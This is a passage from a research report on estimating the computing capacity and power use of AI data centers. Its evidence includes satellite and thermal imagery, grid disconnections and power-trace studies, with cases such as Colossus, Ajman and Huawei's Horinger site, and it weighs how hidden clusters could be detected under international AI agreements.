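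Khazna's next claim, on 21 April 2025, was that the steel structures were complete. The images contradict a plain reading of that claim. One from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end, and others from late May and June show what look like concrete slabs being laid on top of the foundation layer. The steel was only nearing completion in late August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

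Khazna also changed its schedule, first promising that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025 and then, in April 2025, giving December 2026 as the date for the initial phase. An analyst relying on the original schedule would have counted 100 MW of capacity more than a year too early. The images support the later date, since the roof was still unfinished in November 2025.

The images were mostly free, and the building was too unfinished to estimate its cooling. They could still show that a data center was behind schedule, in a country where outsiders have few official documents to check.

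### Colossus 1: substations and cooling

The federation's other case was Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis. An October 2025 image shows three substations. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published the capacities of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The federation inferred that the third had a capacity similar to the 150 MW one because the two looked about the same size. This estimate agrees with the utility's statement in May 2025 that it was building a substation to supply another 150 MW. But the statement came before the image, so the agreement is not much of a test of how well analysts can size substations.

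According to the study, Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment range from roughly 200 to 500 MW, a wide range around the published 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now gives 340 MW of IT power. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site, it said the site had more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs, which is roughly consistent with that figure.

Epoch AI's estimate for this site fell from 340 to 268 MW in September 2025 and returned to 340 MW in November. In between, xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and the third substation didn't appear to be connected. The images don't show whether xAI switched off any chips during those weeks.

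### What thermal images showed in Memphis

An ordinary image can show that a gas turbine is on a site, but usually not whether it is running. This mattered in Memphis, where xAI installed turbines in 2024 without first applying for an air permit. Much of the record comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm that is a party to the dispute and represents the civil rights organization NAACP and local groups.

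According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the county health department found no permits for the site when the center asked in August 2024. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April. The mayor then said that only 15 were running, so the center commissioned thermal images from an aircraft, which showed more than 30 running.

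The Federation of American Scientists instead writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and clearly violated them. The center's dates contradict this, and Fortune (2025) also reports that xAI started running turbines before applying for a permit. xAI therefore had no permit for the 35 turbines to exceed, and the dispute was about whether temporary turbines needed one.

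Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. A lawyer for the center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that 364 days had already passed. The health department also cited a federal exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that the NAACP said typically covers equipment such as construction machinery.

On 2 July 2025, the department issued a permit for 15 turbines with equipment to reduce their nitrogen oxide emissions, and said xAI had met all applicable regulations, according to the Tri-State Defender. The Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI had by then received notice of a lawsuit, and that the company removed the unpermitted turbines. The local air pollution board dismissed an appeal as moot in December 2025. In January 2026, nine months after thermal images showed how many turbines were running, the Environmental Protection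 Agency stated that even portable or temporary turbines require permits.

The same dispute then arose a few miles south in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines power Colossus 2. Thermal drone footage from late January 2026 showed 15 of 27 unpermitted turbines running, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. The state regulator replied that the turbines were mobile units and exempt under state law. Public records obtained by Floodlight show that xAI had used at least 18 of the 27 since November, so a single flight had not captured every turbine in use.

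Counts of the turbines also differed. When the NAACP sued in April 2026, it believed there were 33 at Southaven. The state later confirmed 46 temporary turbines, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI may have added turbines between the counts, and Cleanview's figure may include permanent turbines, for which xAI received a permit in March. xAI said its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines when asked to shut them down, which suggests that much of the site's power came from Southaven.

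Thermal images can show that a turbine is hot, but a hot turbine may be running at full or partial output. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* puts the capacity of the Southaven turbines at nearly 500 MW. If that figure covers the 27 turbines in the footage and they are all about the same size, the 15 that were running could supply at most about 280 MW.

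### Thermal images from space

The Memphis and Southaven images came from an aircraft and a drone, but companies are starting to sell thermal images from satellites. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. A 5.5-meter fan would cover only about two pixels, so the satellite is better for checking whether a row of chillers is warm than for counting fans.

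Thermal images could help with the problem at Abilene, where buildings looked finished before they were operating. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can detect when a data center goes live from the heat of its chillers, substations and cooling plant. SatVu sells these images, so the claim needs independent testing. An image from its earlier satellite shows the heat of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. Heat alone would not distinguish such a mine from an AI data center.

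### How much of the world's AI computing have analysts located?

Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025 with 13 US sites. They held about 2.5 million H100e, which Epoch AI put at about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100e that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 6 November 2026, the database had grown to 96 sites, which Epoch AI estimated held 45% of the world's deployed AI computing (90% interval 30% to 78%). The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the first counts chips delivered and the second counts chips in use.

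The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI estimates both the computing at the sites in its database and the world total, which it bases on chip sales. A rough calculation from power gives a similar answer. The 96 sites have 19.6 GW of facility power, and the 20.2 million AI chips produced by mid-2026 would need about 35 to 50 GW, as calculated earlier, so the database would cover 39% to 56% of the total.

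Epoch AI's database probably misses some kinds of data centers more than others. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, though data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. It finds many sites through news reports, company announcements and existing databases, so it is more likely to miss obscure ones. The database is also concentrated in the United States, with 36 of its 96 sites in five states, including 14 in Texas (Epoch AI's count). Another country's low share of sites may therefore reflect less searching rather than less computing.

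### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, before most of this evidence existed, AI compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of AI computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to tell the number or type of chips, or the power consumption, from an image.

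Nothing on the outside of a data center reliably distinguishes H100s from Rubin chips. Images can show when the building opened, which rules out chips that didn't exist at the time, but this helps only until the owner replaces the original chips.

The number of chips is nearly as hard to determine. The figures for Colossus 1 and Abilene come from company statements. Without such statements, an analyst has to estimate the number of chips from megawatts. The federation's study suggests that images taken before the roof goes on might show how many rows of racks a building will hold, but it doesn't test the idea.

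Visible-light satellite images reveal little about a data center's actual power consumption, as distinct from its capacity, because they can't show how fast its fans are turning. Epoch AI's figure of 60–80% average use is a typical value for large AI sites, not a measurement of any particular site.

The objection now looks too pessimistic about capacity. In the comparisons above, estimates from cooling equipment came within about 16% of the figures in a permit or company filing. All of those sites are in the United States, though, where analysts also had documents to help them identify the equipment and correct mistakes. For Ajman, the federation's study took the 100 MW figure from Khazna's announcement and used the images only to follow construction.

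## Can electricity use show what a cluster is doing?

An electricity meter records how much power a data center is drawing, which satellite images seldom show. But a reading in megawatts is not enough to tell whether the site runs AI, whether it is training a model or serving users, whose model it is, or whether other sites are working on the same one. How much a meter can help answer these questions depends on where it is and how often it takes a reading.

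### Other sites that draw as much power

Many large electricity users have nothing to do with AI. In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with about 10 GW of capacity. That is about half the facility power of the 96 AI sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database.

Hourly readings don't reliably separate these loads from AI. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months, so at hourly resolution it resembles a large, fairly constant industrial load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Other evidence about the site is usually more useful:

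| Site | Load over a day | What separates it from an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | Flat | Very long halls, deliveries of ore products, permits for emissions from the smelting process |
| Chip factory | Flat | Chemical and gas storage, industrial wastewater, a large workforce |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Flat, often with cuts when power is expensive | Cheap buildings or containers, little or no backup power |
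| Ordinary cloud data center | Varies with demand | Often nothing visible from outside; less power per square foot |

Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out than factories because, like AI data centers, they consist of chips and cooling equipment. A miner's profit depends heavily on the price of electricity, so many mines switch off when the grid is short of power. Owners of AI chips, which cost far more than the electricity they use, have less reason to do so. But switching off is becoming a weaker clue, because grid operators now offer faster connections to data centers that agree to cut their use on request. Owners can also convert a mine to AI on the same grid connection, so an old record of what a site does may be wrong.

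Official categories may not distinguish data centers from cryptocurrency mines either. The reliability rules that PJM (2026) proposed in September cover "computational loads", which include both.

### Why training makes power rise and fall

During training, a cluster's power use fluctuates over seconds. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why. In each training step, every GPU first calculates how the model should change, based on its own share of the data. The GPUs then exchange results so that all copies of the model receive the same update. No GPU can start the next step until this exchange is complete.

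A GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can fall close to idle while the GPUs exchange data. Because all the GPUs in the job do this at the same time, the whole building's power draw falls and recovers with them. In a large job on Nvidia H100s, Choukse and colleagues found that most of the variation in power occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. They say the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) gives a similar range and reports that power can change by more than 10 MW in a second.

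Unlike training, serving users (inference) has no common rhythm. Requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work, and servers keep adding new requests to those already running. Demand also changes over the day as users wake up and go to sleep. Inference also usually leaves more power capacity unused. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which training left only about 3% of power capacity unused, compared with about 21% for inference.

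Utilities usually can't see power swings that last only seconds. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. If a training step takes one second, a five-minute reading averages 300 steps, which hides the swing within each one. The readings still show the average load, any daily pattern and any long interruption. A cluster whose load rises every morning and falls every night is probably serving users. A constant load is weaker evidence of training, because an operator can fill quiet hours with experiments or bulk processing that no user is waiting for.

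### Why operators smooth the swings

Data-center operators have reasons other than secrecy to remove the swings in their power use. Power lines and turbines have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of them can cause growing oscillations. In January 2019, an unstable gas plant in Florida set off oscillations in the grid that stopped only when the plant was taken out of service. The plant's disturbance was about 200 MW, and Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could produce a much bigger one.

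Software can fill the dips in power use with dummy calculations, as Meta did at its 150 MW site. Its program can add nearly 800 watts per GPU while the chip waits for data, which would be up to 66 MW across the site's 83,000 GPUs. The program yields the chip when the training job needs it. Ardestani and colleagues report that it slowed the applications by less than 3% and completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a region-wide cluster.

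Nvidia's GB200 can also keep its power above a set floor without extra software. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a floor at 90% of the chip's rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. An analyst who inferred useful computing from a site's energy use would then overestimate the computing by about the same amount. Even with the floor, the hardware's limits allow each GPU's power to vary by at least 20% of its rating.

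Batteries or capacitors in the racks waste less energy than smoothing on the GPU. They charge while the GPUs exchange data and discharge while the GPUs calculate, so the power drawn from the grid stays close to its average. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, because storage large enough to handle the start and end of a job would be expensive.

If smoothing works well, a meter at the edge of the site records a steady load, much like a smelter's. It still measures the total load, but not the swings that would identify it as training. A meter between the storage and the chips would still record those swings, but it would have to be inside the site, and close to the chips if the storage is in the racks.

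### How well can power readings identify training?

Three experiments from 2026 tested whether power measurements can distinguish training from other work. They examined power at very different distances from the chip, and the two that used real hardware needed the most access.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. Much of the signal came from the part of each training step when the GPU updates the model's parameters, which is limited by memory speed and draws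 less power than the rest of the step. Some attempts to disguise training made the classifier less reliable, but all of them slowed the training down.

This result is weak evidence of what a meter at the data center's fence could show. The probe didn't register changes slower than 34 cycles per second, whereas a whole data center's power swings are mostly at 3 or below. The test also used a single GPU, so it didn't include the exchange phase, when GPUs wait for one another and a large cluster's power falls.

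*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp put the mean accuracy at 98.2%. However, the operator's own software delivers these readings and could alter them. Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training a model on a given number of tokens (pieces of text) takes about three times as much energy as processing them once, because calculating the updates takes twice as much work as processing the text. An outsider can use this ratio only if they know how many tokens the site processed, which the utility's meter doesn't record.

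The third experiment is the closest to what an outside inspector might do. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data center. They used a model of training power from Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In this model, each training step has a high-power phase and a low-power phase. Power falls by about 30% in the low phase. One training run dominated the load in half of the simulated cases, and inference replaced it in the other half. Both halves had the same small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background.

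The detection method cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that continues from one piece to the next, allowing it to drift slowly because real runs speed up and slow down when hardware overheats or a network link is congested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of runs with a moderate drift. The new method caught at least 96% in all cases and gave a false alarm in 1% of the cases without a dominant training run.

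A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window is too high for continuous monitoring, because a day has 288 windows and an honest site would cause about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows into a single test, which gave false alarms at only 3 of 2,000 simulated honest sites over a day. Applying that figure to a real site assumes that its false alarms are as independent of each other as the simulated ones.

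The method needs at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it caught only 33% of runs. Even a data center's own equipment may be too slow, since the power supplies in Meta's racks report an average over one second. A utility's five-minute interval is 600 times as long as the half-second limit.

All of this evidence comes from simulated power traces, because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. The researchers built their own model of inference and did not check it against real traces. Bulk inference and other workloads with a regular rhythm can also trigger the detector, as can the chip's own power controller on one tested GPU. Most of the disguises the researchers simulated failed, and the ones that sometimes worked made training much less efficient.

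The method may also miss the largest runs. It searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, or steps of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but steps in very large jobs can take tens of seconds, according to *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* The method could search for slower rhythms, but it would need longer pieces of the recording.

Before these experiments, Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that classifying chip activity from power consumption was "likely difficult" if the operator was a well-resourced state. The newer results suggest that it is feasible with a fast meter and a cooperative or careless operator, but they don't yet show that it works on a real data center with smoothing equipment. Ordinary utility records would not be enough.

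### What sudden disconnections reveal

Faults on the grid occasionally show how much power a group of data centers is drawing at one moment. Many data centers switch to backup power when the voltage dips, and if hundreds of megawatts of demand disconnect at once, the grid operator has to respond. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load in northern Virginia disconnected this way after a transmission line fault. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) treats the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's investigation of that event as a precedent for a larger one two years later.

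On 22 July 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a much larger group of data centers in the same area disconnected from the grid. A network of 1.4 million sensors owned by Ting Labs recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). Savalia put the lost load at 3 GW. *PJM* (2026), from Marcellus Drilling News, a trade site critical of the data centers, put it at about 3.8 GW and called the event the largest such disconnection in PJM's history. In September, PJM gave a figure of nearly 4 GW.

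These figures are unusual because they measure power in use rather than permitted or planned capacity. They are also a lower bound on the power data centers were using nearby, since some probably stayed connected. The 4 GW that disconnected is 43% of the 9.4 GW that Guidi and colleagues estimated as the average draw of 403 hyperscale data centers across the United States. The comparison is rough, because the disconnected load probably included smaller data centers and the event happened more than a year after the study period. Still, it supports Guidi's view that the study's total is a minimum.

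The event is much weaker evidence about AI. Northern Virginia has the world's largest collection of data centers, and many of them run websites, business software and storage. If all 4 GW had supplied B200 chips, those chips would have amounted to about 4 million H100e, but the disconnection doesn't show what share of the power was for AI. The load also came from many buildings with different owners, so it doesn't indicate the size of any one cluster.

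The rise from 1,500 MW to nearly 4,000 MW does not measure growth either, because the number of data centers that disconnect depends on where the fault is, how far the voltage falls and how each owner has set the protective equipment. In November, PJM filed rules with FERC that would require large computing loads to stay connected through brief disturbances. If these rules work, they will make the grid safer but remove this accidental source of evidence.

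### Whose model is it?

The company on the electricity account may not be the one developing the model. At Stargate Abilene, one company developed the site, another owns the chips and a third uses them. Anthropic now rents all of xAI's Colossus 1. A change of tenant like this can transfer a whole site's computing capacity from one AI developer to another without changing its substations or grid connection.

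Chip sales identify owners better than electricity records do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. The paper contrasts this with the 15% of chips at sites that Epoch AI had located, but that share has since risen to about 45%. Sales data can identify a chip's buyer without showing which building the chip is in, and a site's power use does not show who bought its chips.

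Neither kind shows who is using the chips. Large cloud companies own many of them and rent them out by the hour or for years. Choukse and colleagues explain that most of these companies give customers direct access to the GPUs, so even software that smooths a training job's power needs close cooperation between the cloud company and the customer. The cloud company can measure the power and knows which customer has rented the chips, but it doesn't necessarily know what the customer is running. An outsider generally needs a contract, a company statement or a source inside one of the companies to find out whose model a site is working on.

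If a campus runs several independent jobs instead of one large one, their power swings partly cancel. Ten jobs that each swing by 10 MW would typically swing by about 32 MW together, compared with 100 MW for one job of the same total size. An observer with a fast meter might therefore be able to tell one large run from ten small ones.

But the small jobs might not stay independent. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* examines how sharing a power limit could synchronize them. When total demand is high, the site's controls slow the chips, which changes the timing of every job at once. If the jobs did synchronize, their combined power swings would look like those of a single large run.

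### One model, several sites

A training run can also span several data centers. Google trained its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 at multiple sites, so a power record from one of them would have covered only part of the run.

Meta's 150 MW site shows how the choice of boundary affects the estimate. It has five buildings of about 30 MW each, and Meta planned it as part of a 1 GW cluster. Ardestani and colleagues write that Meta changed Nvidia's standard rack design to double the network speed of each GPU, partly because it expected the site to join the larger cluster. An analyst who measured one building would count 3% of the planned cluster, and one who measured the whole site would count 15%. Meta describes the cluster as usable for either training or inference, so the planned total doesn't show that a training run of that size has taken place.

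Choukse and colleagues say that a single training job can fill several data centers on the same grid, where their swings in power use add up. If the sites were far enough apart to be on different grids, the swings would not add up, and each grid operator would record only its own part of the job's power use.

Power readings might still show that the sites are connected. If two data centers train a model in lockstep, they finish each step together, so their power should rise and fall at the same rate. When one site slows down, the other has to wait, and the rhythm at both should change. With a fast meter at each site, an observer could in principle recognize a shared run without knowing who owns the sites. None of the three experiments tested this. Smoothing the power draw would hide the pattern, and so would training methods in which the sites exchange updates only occasionally, although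 Choukse and colleagues note that such methods can reduce a model's accuracy.

Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers work effectively as one. Partly for this reason, they would track chips rather than search for data centers, especially since a state could spread a prohibited run across smaller sites. Ranking companies by their largest site can also be misleading, because a developer that has connected several medium-sized sites may have a larger training run.

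## Could a large AI cluster be hidden?

The owners of the sites described so far announced them, applied for permits or at least built them in full view. An international agreement to limit AI would also have to deal with covert clusters, large groups of AI chips that their owners deliberately conceal. A government that suspects another of building one can't rely on permits or announcements. It has to look for signs the owner can't suppress, and a large cluster always needs electricity and a way to get rid of heat.

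### How energy monitoring would work

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations. Energy monitoring is one of five that a country could use without the suspected country's permission. The monitoring country could obtain grid data through espionage (passive monitoring) or use devices that measure activity on the grid (active monitoring). Satellite images of new transmission lines and substations could supplement either method. An analyst would then estimate computing capacity from the power use, much as in the formulas above. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

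Economists have compared China's energy use with its reported growth to argue that its official growth figures were too high, but a similar check on national totals would not expose a hidden AI cluster. A site that draws 130 MW all year uses 1.1 TWh, or about 0.025% of US electricity consumption, while the grid loses around 5% in its lines. Monitors would need readings for a district or a single line, and the suspected country's own utilities hold those.

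*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require any group of chips larger than 16 H100 equivalents to be in a monitored facility. To locate chips, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would combine power monitoring with mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which a country can demand at a site it suspects. Power data would be most useful early, since unexplained electricity use is a reason to inspect but doesn't prove a violation.

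Electricity records could not be used to enforce the 16-chip limit itself. Two eight-chip H100 servers draw about 20 kW, roughly as much as 17 average US homes. The smallest cluster that power data might reveal is hundreds of times larger.

### Where the 10 MW limit comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, five of which include power monitoring and six satellite surveillance. They then asked what size of data center would be too small for each method to detect. If nobody is hiding the site, they put the limit at about 10,000 H100e, which they equate with 10 MW. Larger sites are mostly detectable, primarily from satellite images.

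The argument that a 10 MW cluster is hard to hide depends on its cooling equipment. Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 10 MW site can justify them, but its building may cover just 2,000 square meters. In a US survey, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A cluster of 1,000 H100e would normally use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioners.

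A smaller cluster's electricity use is also less distinctive. A constant load of 10 MW stands out to a utility, but data centers, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals can have one too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which Pilz and Heim said was probably an undercount. In the United States alone, millions of ordinary commercial customers each have a load similar to that of a 100 kW cluster.

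The main test of the limit used an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range. The result also doesn't show how many false alarms a search would produce. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million buildings, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads, about as many as there are data centers above 10 MW.

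Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Epoch AI (2026) says that data centers below 100 MW are harder to find, a limit ten times higher. Its search starts from public sources, where a covert site would not appear.

A 10 MW site could use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. The Colossus 2 site in Memphis started with about 120 such chillers for roughly 200 MW, so a 10 MW site would need about six of the same type, which would not look unusual on a large hospital.

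### What the limit means for newer chips

As with any threshold in megawatts, more computing fits under this one with each chip generation. The table uses the values from earlier in the report, with a peak PUE of 1.2.

| Chip | Facility power for 10,000 H100e | Facility power for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17.5 MW | 175 MW |
| B200 | 10 MW | 100 MW |
| Rubin | 3.4 MW | 34 MW |

A cluster with 10,000 H100e of computing capacity needs 10 MW if it uses B200s but 3.4 MW if it uses Rubin chips. The largest site that Clymer's classifier missed was close to 3.4 MW. A 10 MW site full of Rubin chips would have nearly 30,000 H100e.

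Whether a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e matters depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. At 30% utilization with 8-bit numbers, the cluster could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, in about two days. Other proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, which the cluster would reach in about three weeks, or 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take it more than five years. A cluster of 100,000 H100e could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about six and a half months. A single site too small to detect could therefore defeat an agreement with a low limit, while an agreement with a high limit could still work despite some hidden sites.

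### Generating power off the grid

These estimates assume that the owner isn't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners deliberately concealed their clusters, nobody could rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They did not model concealment in detail and acknowledge that the range is very uncertain.

The most direct way to avoid grid monitoring is to generate power off the grid. The servers for 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or about 175 MW with other IT equipment and cooling. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US has at least 100 naval reactors, with electrical outputs of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a prohibited training run, though not easily.

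But on-site generation produces more heat. A steam plant typically turns only about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, so supplying 130 MW releases about 260 MW of waste heat. The chips then turn the electricity into another 130 MW of heat. In total, the site would have to get rid of three times as much heat as a cluster on grid power. Gas generators waste less heat but need a steady supply of fuel, usually from a pipeline. At the emission rates in the Texas permits, generating 130 MW would also emit about 560,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year. In Memphis, thermal images taken from an aircraft showed how many turbines were running. A state can close its airspace to aircraft but can't keep satellites from passing overhead, though their thermal images are less sharp.

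Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade thermal imaging, such as putting the cluster underground and releasing its heat into a large body of water. Removing 130 MW by warming water 5 °C would take about 6 cubic meters of water per second. Placing the data center inside a power plant, another of their examples, would disguise both its heat and its electricity use. A nuclear plant that generates 1 GW already releases roughly 2 GW of waste heat, so a 130 MW cluster would add only 6% or 7%. But the plant would deliver 13% less electricity than its size suggests. Inspectors might notice the difference by comparing the plant's fuel records with its grid output, but they would probably need the state's cooperation to get that data.

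Sensors near a suspected site could pick up vibrations from pumps and compressors, even underground. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching. Owners could also dampen the vibrations.

### Splitting the cluster or disguising it

A state could also spread the chips over many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, which together could do a large training run. Each would need about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 US homes use. They think a state could probably hide a site of that size if it had the chips. They also argue that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford to split up the chips, even if this made training 30% more expensive.

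Dispersal makes each site harder to find but gives inspectors more chances. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding any particular site, independent of the others. The chance of finding at least one of 20 would then be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If each site had a 2% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would be 33%. The sites' chances of being found would not be fully independent, since a good disguise for one would probably work for all of them. Finding one site might not lead to the others, but it would give other countries a reason to demand inspections.

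An ordinary data center may be the simplest disguise for an AI cluster. More than 80% of data-center power in 2024 was not for AI, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, and hundreds of sites already draw over 10 MW. If an owner replaced the servers in one of them with AI chips, the building, substation and electricity bill could look normal. Only an inspection would show the difference, and governments would resist inspections of data centers that run classified networks. A factory or smelter would be a weaker disguise, because it should have deliveries, workers and emissions that match its electricity use.

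Cost is unlikely to stop a state from building a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost roughly $3.1 billion. But buying that many chips leaves records with sellers, banks and customs offices, and a new site takes many months to build, during which satellites can observe it.

The owner of a covert cluster is at greater risk from its builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom could talk. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for verified information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. They also suggest regular interviews in person, because a determined state could stop its employees from contacting inspectors. Splitting the cluster among small sites means fewer people at each, but this helps the owner only if most of the staff don't know what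 the project is for.

### How many chips are missing?

Koopmanschap and Barten also looked for an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, leaving on the order of a million, which they treat as an approximate upper limit.

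A million H100s at one site would need about 1.45 GW of IT power, more than any AI site in Epoch AI's November ranking. Physical constraints would therefore limit the size of a single hidden cluster long before the supply of missing chips did. The bound on missing chips makes more sense as a limit on all hidden clusters combined.

Even so, the real total could be higher, because knowing who owns a chip is not the same as knowing where it is. A state that violated an agreement could order a known company to move its chips to a secret site. The count would be more useful if inspectors could also check that each company still had the chips it had bought.

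Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that smugglers have brought about 452,000 H100e into China, with a 90% range from 193,500 to 1.345 million. The gap between the low and high ends is more than 11 times the size of a 100,000 H100e cluster. When US prosecutors revealed a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

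### Huawei's Horinger data center

China is the most important test of these methods outside the United States because its companies own a large share of the world's AI chips and outsiders have far fewer official documents to work with. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) estimates that the data center Huawei operates in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. By Epoch AI's estimate, the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

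Epoch AI dated each building's start mostly from images:

| Date | Evidence | Total H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing, after an official ceremony | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, some cooling fans turning | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked in front | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 81,000 | 170 MW |
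| December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2: a local government notice of completion, plus three months to install servers | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6: construction times of earlier buildings | 141,000 | 351 MW |

The images could show turning fans because many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade leaves colored fringes. In March 2026, Epoch AI also saw what looked like water vapor above Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4, where a crane was still standing, so it waited until May to count Building 4.

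Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI checked the site's power. The cooling equipment on the four densely cooled buildings, including Building 2, could remove 286 MW of heat. The site's substation has a capacity of 304 MW, and its backup generators have a capacity of 230 MW. Those four buildings are forecast to use 216 MW of IT power, so they would need 260 to 300 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, which the substation could supply.

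The same check shows how much the estimate relies on official information. Epoch AI multiplies its capacity figures by the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the site. That share is 76%, and 216 MW is about 76% of the cooling capacity. If Huawei has filled its own buildings, the real figure could be about a third higher. A covert cluster would have no published occupancy rate to use in such an estimate.

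Images do not identify the chips either. According to Xataka, Epoch AI inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older Ascend 910B from Huawei's chip sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. By Huawei's figures, a 910C has 76% of the speed of an H100. These numbers give about 82,000 H100 equivalents, in line with the published estimate.

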